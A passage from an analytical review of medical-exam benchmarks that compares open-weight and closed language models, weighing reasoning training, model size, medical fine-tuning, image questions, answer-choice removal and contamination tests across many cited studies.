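Llama's weaker Chinese can't be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter R1 is a retrained Llama. But some of the general-purpose models' Chinese scores look too low. Qwen3 235B scored only 55.1% on these exams, while the Qwen 3 model that Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested scored 92.5% on China's 2021 licensing exam. The exams differ, and the models' sizes may too, but neither difference easily explains a 37-point gap. Formatting errors are an unlikely cause, since Bi and colleagues found that about 96% of the Qwen models' replies had the right format.

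The models don't all seem to have answered the same US questions. The US set should contain 374 questions, because the other English set has 79, and scores such as 77.27% and 69.52% fit that number. But other models scored exactly 95.50% and 97.00%, which are impossible on 374 questions but possible on 200. Comparisons between these two groups of models are therefore unreliable.

The study's limit on answer length works in the other direction, because it probably cost the reasoning models more points.

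### The same model with and without reasoning training

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a fairer test because they share a base model and were released less than a month apart. Only R1 had full reasoning training. It beat V3 by 3.0 points on China's 2021 licensing exam and by 1.2 points on Tang and colleagues' questions in Chinese and English. These leads are far below 20 points, partly because V3 already scored high, but R1 still made over 40% fewer mistakes than V3 on the 2021 exam.

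Yang and colleagues tested more of these pairs on GlobMed-Bench, where lower scores left models more room to improve. The figures are averages over six tasks in twelve languages.

| Base model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 69.2% | 74.6% | +5.4 |
| Phi-4 | 55.9% | 63.8% | +7.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B | | | +4.7 to +6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | Not given here | Not given here | −2.6 |

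On the four exam-style sets alone, DeepSeek gained about 5.8 points, so the inference tasks don't explain the gain. Other models besides Phi-4-mini also got worse. In *Medmarks*, most reasoning models beat the ordinary versions of the same model, but the reasoning versions of Mistral's small Ministral models did worse on almost every test. The researchers couldn't tell whether the training had been too short, had made the models forget things, or had gone wrong in some other way.

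Reasoning training usually adds about 3 to 8 points, and less on tests where models already score highly. That is enough to explain much of the gap in late 2024. OpenAI's o1, released that December, led Llama 3.1 405B by 8.3 points on Vals AI's MedQA test, and the leading open models had no comparable training. A month later, DeepSeek-R1 cut o1's lead over open models to 5.7 points. Reasoning training explains much less of the gap in 2026, because the best open-weight models have it too.

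### Does more computation per answer help?

The computation a model does to answer a question is roughly proportional to its active parameters multiplied by the tokens it uses, so a small model that writes a lot can do more computation than a large one. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, Qwen 3.5 9B used about three times as many tokens per question as DeepSeek V4 Flash. Qwen has 9 billion active parameters and DeepSeek has 13 billion, so Qwen did about twice as much computation, but it scored 11 points lower on MedBullets.

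Token count alone is also a poor guide to accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the study, used slightly more tokens per question than GPT-5.6 Luna.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a more controlled test because users can set their reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In *Medmarks*, raising gpt-oss 120B from medium to high effort increased its win rate on the checkable tasks from 0.577 to 0.587. GPT-5.1 at medium effort had a win rate of 0.640 and used only slightly fewer tokens than gpt-oss 120B at medium effort. The extra effort closed only about 15% of the gap between the two models. OpenAI released them about three months apart, so most of the gap probably comes from size, training data or other parts of the training.

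In another comparison, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort. It still averaged about 80.3% on the four exam-style sets, compared with 78.5% for gpt-oss-120B, which always reasons. This also suggests that reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-5's lead may come from more medical knowledge or better handling of the less common languages.

In Medmarks, reasoning models typically wrote more on questions they got wrong, probably because those questions were harder. Writing more after choosing an answer may not help. When Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked for a reason for every option, all four models scored 4 to 15 points lower than when they only picked one.

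Another way to use more computation is to ask several models and take the majority answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with six of the larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The group scored 87.5% across the four question sets, compared with 86.8% for V4 Pro alone and 88.3% for the closed Qwen 3.7 Plus. Nearly all the improvement over V4 Pro came from PubMedQA, which isn't an exam, and the group did slightly worse on MedQA.

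### What medical training adds

In medical training, a developer takes a finished general model and continues training it on medical text, or on medical questions paired with good answers. This adjusts weights that already encode a great deal of general knowledge. It is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, but it can damage abilities that the new material doesn't exercise, such as following instructions or working in other languages.

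Google's MedGemma 27B is a good test of medical training because Google built it on Gemma 3 27B, which has the same size and design. The *HealMed* rows in the table cover only exam-style questions.

| Test | Language | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HealMed* | English | 67.3% | 80.0% | +12.7 |
| *HealMed* | Thai | 63.7% | 70.0% | +6.3 |
| *HealMed* | Swahili | 58.3% | 59.0% | +0.7 |
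| *HealMed* | Zulu | 46.3% | 33.0% | −13.3 |
| GlobMed-Bench, six tasks | Twelve languages | 58.8% | 64.8% | +6.0 |
| MIR, 2018 to 2025 | Spanish | 75.8% | 73.5% | −2.3 |
| MIR, 2025 only | Spanish | 76.8% | 77.8% | +1.0 |

In *HealMed*, medical training improved performance greatly in English, did not help in Swahili and reduced performance in Zulu. The study's strict limit on answer length may partly explain the Zulu result, because Yang and colleagues found that MedGemma outperformed Gemma in all twelve languages they tested, including Zulu. In *Medmarks*, which is mostly in English, MedGemma's win rate was 0.502 and Gemma's was 0.461.

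The MIR result is the clearest exception. MedGemma trailed by 2.3 points across 1,552 questions (95% interval 0.4 to 4.3), so the deficit is probably real. It was also behind in 13 of the 18 specialties with enough questions to compare. Medical training reduced the model's overconfidence, but its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better.

The way the researchers asked the questions may have affected the results. For the scores in the table, the models had to choose an option immediately. On the 108 questions for which they also had to give reasons, MedGemma scored 67% and Gemma 62%, although Gemma had scored higher on the same questions when neither model had to give reasons. MedGemma's lead amounts to only five or six questions, so it could be due to chance.

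Medical training may help more with open-ended tasks than with exams. Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model based on Qwen3 235B, scored slightly below Qwen's own reasoning version on the checkable tasks in *Medmarks*, but well above it on the open-ended ones. *Medmarks* also reports a gain for AntAngelMed, a medical version of the general model Ling Flash 2.0, but gives it as 0.035 in the text and 0.002 in one of the tables.

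### Earlier medical models and GlobMed

Earlier medical models include Meditron (2023), a Llama model with further training on medical text, and OpenBioLLM (2024). According to Bi and colleagues, such models have not consistently beaten general-purpose ones.

Yang and colleagues found that both sizes of OpenBioLLM did worse than Llama 3.1 models of the same size. On BioNLI, one of the inference tasks, the 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM got only about 11% right in English. That is far worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The comparison with Llama 3.1 is also slightly unfair, because OpenBioLLM is based on the older Llama 3. Three of the four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, a family of medical reasoning models, improved on their general counterparts, mostly by less than 4 points, while the smallest did worse than its counterpart.

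Yang and colleagues then trained four small models, with 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, and report an average relative gain of nearly 40%. MedGemma 4B rose 15.3 points, from 42.0% to 57.3%, and Qwen3 4B rose 18.4 points, from 43.8% to 62.2%. The largest gains were in the African languages.

The training and test questions came from separate parts of the same datasets, so the models could learn each test's style and expected answer format as well as medicine. This probably mattered in the African languages, since Qwen3 4B scored about 3% on BioNLI in Wolof before training, which suggests that it rarely gave a valid answer. MedGemma 4B did slightly worse on HeadQA, the set of Spanish exam questions, after training.

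Even after this training, Qwen3 4B was 15 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best closed model in the study. Yang and colleagues can't release the trained models' weights because part of the training data is restricted.

Medical training probably doesn't explain the closed models' lead. The leading closed models are mostly general-purpose, and in the New York University study GPT-5 beat both AI tools sold for clinical use. Closed developers may include a lot of medical text in their general training, but they don't publish enough detail for anyone to check.

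### Learning from closed models' outputs

Lambert attributes the steady lag to open developers training on the outputs of the best closed models. This is hard to test in medicine because, as Bi and colleagues note, the developers of the 172 models they tested haven't documented their training data in enough detail to check what is in it.

For two of their four models, Yang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B write three worked solutions to each training question. They favored questions on which all three solutions were correct and followed similar reasoning. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 mini checked the logic, and medical experts read ten examples from each dataset. Closed Claude models then translated the solutions into the twelve languages.

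So the medical reasoning came from an open-weight model, and the closed models checked and translated it. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models also learned from an open-weight model, the full R1. These cases show that open developers no longer need a closed model to write out the reasoning, but not how much other open models have learned from closed ones. Yang and colleagues mixed the worked solutions with ordinary training questions, so their results don't show how much the solutions helped.

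### Which explanations have the best evidence

The table ranks the factors by how strong the evidence is that they change exam scores.

| Factor | Best evidence | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Same base model with and without it, from several developers | Usually 3 to 8 points |
| Size | Three pairs of open models, each from one developer and one month | 6 to 10 points |
| Release date | Models of similar size but different ages, from different developers | Up to 24 points over 20 months |
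| Computation per answer | One model at different effort levels | Small |
| Medical training | Gemma and MedGemma | From a large gain to a loss |
| Training data | Chinese models' lead on Chinese exams | Unknown |
| Learning from closed models | No controlled comparison | Unknown |

Reasoning training has the best evidence of any explanation, but it accounts for little of the gap that remains in 2026 because the leading open models have it too. Release date matters mainly in studies that compare models of different ages. OpenAI's open and closed models differ little in age or in tokens per answer in the closest comparisons, so the most likely causes of the gap between them are size and training data. OpenAI hasn't published either for its closed models, so researchers can't separate their effects.

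## Questions with images

Medical exams include X-rays, ECGs, microscope slides and photographs of rashes, but most public question sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, contain only text. Equal scores on these sets therefore don't show that open-weight models can interpret medical images as well as closed-weight ones.

The share of questions with images varies by exam. Spain's January 2025 residency exam had images in 25 of its 200 questions, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty*. In the recent Japanese exams in *JMed48k*, the share ranges from 4% for nurses to 44% for dentists.

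### How a model takes in a picture

A vision-language model accepts both pictures and text. Its image encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. A further step converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words, so the model can process the picture and the question as one sequence. Many encoders shrink large pictures first, which can remove fine detail.

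Models without an image encoder can read only the text of a question. DeepSeek-R1 is one of them, so tests with images leave out an open-weight model that did well on many text exams.

In 2023, closed models also did poorly on image questions. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT in Navigating the Spanish Medical Residency Entrance Examination* reports that GPT-4, tested in Spanish, correctly answered 87% of the text questions on Spain's 2022 exam but only 3 of the 23 image questions. In English, it got 6 of the 23 right, about what guessing would achieve.

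### Korea's licensing exam

The largest comparison on a physicians' exam, *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), uses 1,534 questions with 2,043 images from the Korean exams of 2012 to 2023. Each question has five options. About 70% have one image, 28% have two, and 39 questions have more. X-rays make up 29% of the images, photographs and diagrams 27%, and CT scans 16%.

The researchers tested 5 closed and 46 open-weight models, with the same prompt and no worked examples. The table shows some of the results.

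| Model | Type | All questions | One image | Two images | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 96.9% | 97.7% | 96.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 96.9% | 97.6% | 95.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 93.9% | 94.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning version | Open | 83.7% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 76.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | Open | 78.7% | 80.0% | 75.1% | 80.3% |
| Lingshu-32B | Open, medical | 66.1% | 66.8% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
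| VARCO-VISION 2.0 14B | Open, Korean | 43.2% | 43.7% | 43.0% | 33.3% |

The best open model was 13.2 points behind the best closed ones and made 5.3 times as many mistakes. Release dates don't explain the gap, because Qwen3-VL-32B came out two months after GPT-5 and still scored 10 points lower. Size may explain some of the gap. Choi and colleagues did not test the largest Qwen3-VL model, which has 235 billion parameters, so 13 points may overstate the gap between the best models.

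The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B was 12.5 points on questions with one image and 15.5 on those with two, an increase within sampling error. There are too few questions with three or more images to measure the gap, since each score could be off by 10 points or more.

Korean training did not make up for weaker general ability. VARCO-VISION, the best of the five models specialised in Korean, scored 10 points below the ordinary version of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Reasoning training helped much more, raising Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.8% to 74.2% and the 32B model from 76.5% to 83.7%. Medical training again had mixed effects. Lingshu-32B scored 3.1 points higher than the general model it came from, while MedGemma 27B scored slightly lower than Gemma 3 27B.

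### Is the gap wider on pictures than on text?

For 2022 and 2023, Choi and colleagues also report scores on the text questions from the same Korean exams. *JMed48k* allows a similar comparison for Japan. The table pools the two Korean years and compares the best closed model with the best open one that accepts images.

| Exam | Questions | Closed model | Open model | Points gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
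| Korea, physicians | Text | Gemini 3 Pro, 98.9% | Qwen3-VL-32B, 86.2% | 12.7 | 13 |
| Korea, physicians | Image | Gemini 3 Pro, 95.7% | Qwen3-VL-32B, 82.4% | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Japan, physicians | Text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.0% | Qwen3.5 397B, 94.4% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Japan, physicians | Image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 93.7% | Qwen3.5 397B, 86.8% | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Japan, eleven professions | Text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95.5% | Qwen3.5 397B, 86.5% | 9.0 | 3.0 |
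| Japan, eleven professions | Image | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.7% | Qwen3.5 397B, 63.6% | 16.1 | 1.8 |

On the Korean exams, the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-32B looks the same on image questions and text-only questions, but almost half of the text-only gap comes from the first 20 questions of each exam, on which Gemini scored 95% and Qwen about 53%. These are probably the questions on Korean health law, which need no images. Without them, the text-only gap would be about 8 points, which is about 5 points narrower than the image gap. With roughly 300 image questions, the sampling error on that 5-point difference is about 6 points either way.

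In Japan, the points gap nearly doubles on image questions, but the error ratio falls because both models make many more mistakes. (The Korean text ratio of 13 is unreliable because Gemini made only three mistakes.)

The Japanese comparison also gives the open model, Qwen3.5 397B, an advantage because it came out eleven months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it did better on the image questions than two other closed models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.20.

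### Whether the gap has moved since 2024

*WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough starting point. It compared four closed models with six open ones of up to 34 billion parameters on 568 questions from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain, each with one image. GPT-4o, a closed model, did best overall, with 88% on the Japanese questions, 75% on the Brazilian ones in Portuguese and 58% on the Israeli ones in Hebrew. The open LLaVA-NeXT models did worst. Several scored between 24% and 46% on the Israeli questions, some no better than guessing.

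*KokushiMD-10* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,588 questions from the exams for ten Japanese health professions, about a fifth of them with images. On the 500-mark physicians' exam, GPT-4o averaged 437 and the open-weight Qwen2-VL-72B averaged 371, a gap of 66 marks, or 13% of the total. The images seem to have added little to GPT-4o's score, since it averaged 433 in the study's text-only mode.

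That 13% is well above the gaps of 3.6 and 6.9 points for Japanese physicians in the table, so open models have probably caught up somewhat on the exam as a whole. The comparison is weaker evidence about image questions, because Liu and colleagues don't report a separate score for them. Part of the change also comes from release dates. Qwen2-VL-72B was only four months newer than GPT-4o, so it had a smaller advantage than Qwen3.5 had over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

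### Do the models use the pictures?

A model can often answer an image question without the image. One Korean question describes a 67-year-old man with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, shows a CT scan of his brain and asks for the diagnosis. The description alone suggests subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which is one of the options. To find out whether a picture matters, researchers have to change it and ask the same question again.

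In a study of models that a hospital can run, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B 171 questions from Spain's residency exam, the MIR. They tested each question with its own picture, with no picture and with a picture from another question. Gemma scored 67.8% with the right picture, 69.6% with none and 67.3% with the wrong one. MedGemma scored 62.6%, 64.9% and 63.2% in the same order. The 95% intervals are consistent with a benefit of at most about 3 points from the right picture.

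Removing or swapping the pictures changed 13% to 20% of the answers, so the models didn't ignore them completely. But about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Each model answered more than half of the questions correctly whether the picture was original, swapped or missing, so the text was enough for those questions. Both models had to choose an option immediately and might have used the pictures better if they had reasoned first.

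A second Spanish study appears to show the opposite for closed models. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the January 2026 exams, mainly to compare which questions were hard for models and for people. They uploaded the pictures for the doctors' exam by hand, but their software sent only the text of the nurses' and pharmacists' exams.

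| Exam | Pictures | Image questions | Other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Supplied | 89.9% | 96.6% | 6.7 |
| Nurses and pharmacists | Withheld | 71.2% | 95.1% | 23.9 |

The contrast remains after adjustment for how hard human candidates found each question. The second row may understate the drop because it leaves out ten nursing questions with pictures, of which GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort got at most one right. The researchers left them out because they had no usable data on candidates' answers to them.

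The two studies still can't show that only closed models use pictures. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the picture, so any difference in accuracy came from the picture. García-Hidalgo and colleagues never asked a question both ways. Their two rows cover different exams, and each has only 24 image questions. The nursing and pharmacy questions might have been harder for the models even with the pictures, and the researchers reject a causal interpretation of their results.

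An Italian study, *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025), is a closer match to the MIR test. The researchers chose 60 questions from a national medical exam that they judged impossible to answer properly without the image, then replaced each image with a blank one.

| Closed model | Real image | Blank image | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
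| GPT-5 mini | 88.0% | 79.5% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 81.3% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 55.3% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 5.6 |

Three of the four closed models lost less than 10 points, and with 60 questions those losses are hard to distinguish from the open models' results in Spain. GPT-4o lost far more, largely because it refused to answer when it had no real image. This shows mainly that GPT-4o detected the missing image, though the researchers call it the strongest evidence of image use. The other models often described image details that weren't there. Several reported abnormalities in a blank image that had replaced a heart tracing, and used them to justify their answers.

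A harder test is to replace the image with one that should reverse the answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Four of the systems they tested did use the X-ray, but after the swap they still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which a model relying on the image should have changed.

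*JMed48k* is the best test of closed and open models together. It gave 20 models 2,579 Japanese image questions, with and without the pictures. The GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models got 22% to 28% of the questions right only with the picture and less than 6% right only without it, a net gain of at least 16 points. The stronger open general models got about 20% right only with the picture and 7% to 10% right only without it, a net gain of roughly 10 to 13 points. Part of the closed models' lead on these questions therefore comes from using the pictures better, although GPT-5 missed a few questions without them because it refused to answer. The medically specialised open models, including MedGemma, gained almost nothing from the pictures, which fits the Spanish result.

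The benefit also depended heavily on the profession. Pictures raised the closed models' scores by 5.7 points on physicians' questions, 31.6 on pharmacists' and 35.3 on nurses'. Physicians' questions often pair a scan with a detailed case history, and closed models answered 68% of the questions with scans correctly when the scans were left out. Questions about charts or chemical structures rarely describe what the picture shows. If Spanish exams are similar, García-Hidalgo and colleagues withheld the pictures from the two professions' exams where they help most, which could explain much of the larger drop.

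## Whether equal exam scores mean equal medical ability

Sceptics accept that open-weight models have caught up with closed ones on exams such as MedQA, but doubt that they have caught up in medical ability. They argue that exam scores exaggerate what models know, because models pick up hints from the answer choices or have seen the questions before, and that the scores exaggerate it more for open models. Only the second claim affects the gap. If a closed and an open model both score 90% on an exam and would both score 60% on a fairer test, they are still level, but if the open model would score only 50%, their equal exam scores are misleading.

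### The same questions without the choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models on the 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, first with the answer choices and then without them. In the second test, each model wrote its own answer, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared it with the official one. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each model lost between 24 and 40 points.

The table shows both closed models and four of the open ones. The researchers tested GPT-OSS 120B separately, and it is not in the averages. The last column gives the share of hidden questions that each model could work out from the answer choices alone, which the researchers used as a sign of memorisation.

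| Model | Weights | With choices | Without choices | Drop in points | Questions reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 25.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Closed | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 21.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Open | 84.0% | 56.8% | 27.1 | 21.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | Open | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 17.9% |
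| Qwen 3.5 9B | Open | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 13.8% |

With answer choices, Luna led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.9 points. Without them, it led by 5.9 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 9, so the multiple-choice format had hidden a real difference. On MedQA alone, the lead grew from 0.2 points to 7.4. But Qwen 3.7 Plus, the other closed model, led DeepSeek by only 0.7 points in both formats. Without the choices, Luna led Qwen by almost as much as it led DeepSeek, so closed weights don't explain its lead.

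When the answer choices were removed, the average lead of larger models over smaller ones from the same developer grew from 10.1 points to 13.4. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. That is true in points, but the smaller models went from making 1.8 times as many errors as the larger ones to 1.3 times as many, because the larger models also made far more mistakes without the choices. Four of the six larger models have open weights, so this result is mainly about size rather than the difference between open and closed weights.

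The models that a hospital could run on a single graphics card seem to lose the most when the answer choices are removed. On MedQA, MedGemma 27B was 2.7 points behind Luna with the choices and 20.4 points behind without them. Qwen 3.5 9B went from 2.8 points behind to 21.3. The error ratio for both models rose from 1.5 to 1.9.

Part of that loss may come from the models reasoning less. Qwen 3.5 9B, which used its reasoning mode only for the multiple-choice test, went from about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt, to about 530 without the choices. MedGemma 27B fell from about 1,600 tokens to 180, and most of those 180 must have been the question, so it can have written hardly any reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically specialised models rely more on the choices, but the two MedGemma models also wrote the least when the choices were missing.

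GPT-OSS 20B, another small model, kept reasoning, using about 900 tokens per question. Its gap to Luna on MedQA grew only from 9.3 points to 14.5, and its error ratio fell from 2.8 to 1.6. The answer choices probably make small models look better than they are, but the jump from 3 points to 20 overstates the effect.

### How much of the drop is lost knowledge?

Some exam questions make no sense without their answer options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, and a model that cannot see the options could write any number of true statements. Other questions have several reasonable answers, but only one matches the answer key.

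In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having GPT-4.1 reword the last sentence of each question and discard questions that depended on their answer options. This removed over a quarter of the MedMCQA questions but only 14 of the 1,273 in MedQA. A second model then matched each written answer to the closest original option, and a third reviewed answers that fitted none.

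With this procedure, GPT-OSS 120B fell only from about 87% to 83% across questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU, compared with a 27-point drop in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test. The questions differ somewhat, and matching answers to the nearest option is generous because a vague answer can still count as correct. Even so, most of the 31-point average drop probably reflects unsuitable questions, strict marking and shorter reasoning rather than missing knowledge.

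Cocchieri and colleagues found no sign that the choices help open models more. The closed GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each lost between 4 and 5 points, about the same as the open GPT-OSS 120B. They also asked every question in seven versions, for example with Roman numerals instead of letters, or with the right answer always last. GPT-5 mini answered all seven versions correctly for 58% of questions, GPT-OSS 120B for 54% and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 46%.

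The answer options contain clues to the correct answer. Cocchieri and colleagues report that some models scored above 50% when they saw only the four options and no question, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing.

A smaller comparison suggests that the gap is wider without answer choices. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.7% with choices and 88.9% without, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.4% and 80.9%. The closed model's lead grew from 4.3 points to 8.0, but neither model's drop was statistically significant, and Gemini 3 Pro is ten months newer than R1. The researchers considered most of Gemini's mistakes clinically reasonable, which again suggests that marking against a single key understates the quality of written answers.

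### Have the models memorised the questions?

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorisation by showing a model only the answer choices and asking it to write the original question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. The best models wrote a matching question in about a quarter of cases.

A well-informed reader could often reconstruct a question from its answer choices without having seen it, so a model's success at this doesn't prove that it memorized the question. For example, if the options are direct inguinal, oblique inguinal, femoral, scrotal and spigelian hernia, the question almost certainly describes where a hernia lies and asks for its name. Two AI raters examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither found one that reproduced a distinctive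 detail of the original. However, the prompt had told models not to invent patient details, so this check could easily have missed real memorization.

In a second, more convincing check, the researchers gave each model the first half of each of 180 questions and asked for the rest, sometimes naming the dataset and sometimes not. A model that had memorised MedQA should do better when told the source. On average, naming the dataset made no difference to how closely the completions matched the real text. Only 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word when the prompt named the dataset, and 4 when it didn't.

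Models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. But easy questions are also easier to reconstruct, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared different models on the same question.

These results don't rule out contamination, since a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it. But they don't support the idea that DeepSeek caught up through memorisation. Both closed models reconstructed more questions than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. Luna scored 88.6% on the questions it could not reconstruct, and Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 88.0% on theirs, so the three were as close as before.

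Tests that keep some questions secret can detect contamination more directly. On general benchmarks, open models lag further behind on private questions than on public ones. There is less evidence from medical tests. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests models on requests for specialist advice, published 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. Two deliberately contaminated systems were built for comparison, one with the public answers in its prompt and one trained on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed that pattern, but this doesn't rule out contamination on other tests such as MedQA, whose questions and answers have been online for much longer.

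Another approach is to compare a model's performance on cases from before and after its training data ends. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from English and Chinese medical forums. Of these models, 84% did worse on cases that appeared after their training cutoff. Contamination would produce this result, but so would changes in medical guidelines after the cutoff. The 84% figure combines closed and open models, so it doesn't show which kind benefits more from having seen old cases.

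### Altered questions

Another way to test for inflated scores is to change questions so that memorised answers no longer work. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions.

| Model | Weights | Original | Altered | Drop in points |
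|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | Closed | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Three closed non-reasoning models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, lost between 26 and 37 points. One open model lost the least and another lost the most. Reasoning training explains the pattern much better than openness does, since the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, lost the fewest points. o3-mini answered two more of the original questions correctly than R1 did, but three fewer of the altered ones. With only 68 questions, neither difference means much, but the result contradicts the claim that open models' scores are always more inflated than those of closed models.

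A much larger study from Poland shows how far scores can fall. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) altered about 26,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. Some of the questions came from official English versions of the exams.

One type of alteration changed questions that list several statements and offer combinations of them as options. One example, about the side effects of chemotherapy, has the options "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows that statement 1 is true and statement 3 is false can pick "1, 2" while knowing nothing about statement 2. In the altered version, the model must list the true statements itself, so it has to judge all three. Other alterations removed options such as "A and B are correct", or replaced the right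 answer with "none of the answers is correct".

Lasik and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models. They also made a separate set of questions open-ended and had DeepSeek V4 Pro mark the answers. The table gives the average for each group of seven models and for the best single model.

| Models | Original questions | Same questions, altered | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 62.6% | 25.7% | 44.1% |
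| Polish-language | 41.0% | 11.4% | 33.0% |
| Medically specialised | 44.9% | 17.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (general) | 77.3% | 47.0% | 63.1% |

Medical training again did not clearly reduce the drop. MedGemma 27B fell from 60.8% to 14.1%, further than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, which fell from 60.0% to 19.9%.

Some of the drop in scores has causes other than weak medical knowledge. The altered questions are harder for anyone, because an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. The study has no human scores for comparison. Where possible, the researchers also restricted the models' output to the answer itself, which left no room for reasoning.

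Some models seem to have mishandled the question format. Gemma 3 12B got 2.6% of the questions with lists of statements right on the Polish final exam for doctors and 41.3% on the English version. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored higher on the altered Polish questions than on the originals. The researchers attributed this to its tendency to choose "none of the answers is correct" regardless of whether that was the right answer.

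The marks for open-ended answers are also uncertain, because DeepSeek's verdicts agreed only moderately well with those of medical experts (a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). AI judges tended to accept answers containing made-up medical terms, while doctors usually rejected such answers.

Lasik and colleagues also tested for contamination by asking six models to pick a question's original wording from among several paraphrases. The contamination estimates for Qwen3.5-35B were about 9% for the 2015 exams, 6% for 2020 and 10% for 2026. The 2026 questions were too recent to have leaked into the training data, so the similar estimates for the older exams look like noise. A web search for 194 questions from a 2023 final exam found 169 of them, but only 36 with the correct answer. The researchers found no board-exam questions together with their answers.

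The Polish study is good evidence that standard scores overstate open models' medical ability, but it included none of the leading closed models, so it can't show whether their scores would have fallen less.

### Which questions models find hard

Exams for people rely on the assumption that a candidate who answers the hard questions correctly can usually answer the easy ones too, so a few hundred questions are enough to judge the candidate's overall knowledge. If different questions are hard for a model, the same score is weaker evidence of its overall knowledge.

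García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared human and model performance on 828 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists. For each question, they recorded the share of human candidates who answered correctly and the share of correct answers from twelve set-ups of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. The correlation between the two was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions ranked in the same order of difficulty for people and models.

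The correlation was bound to be below 1, because all twelve set-ups answered the same 81% of the questions correctly, which leaves little difference in difficulty to measure. To allow for this, the researchers simulated models with a higher level of the same kind of ability people have, and got a correlation of 0.63. The real models therefore differed from people in more than their level of ability.

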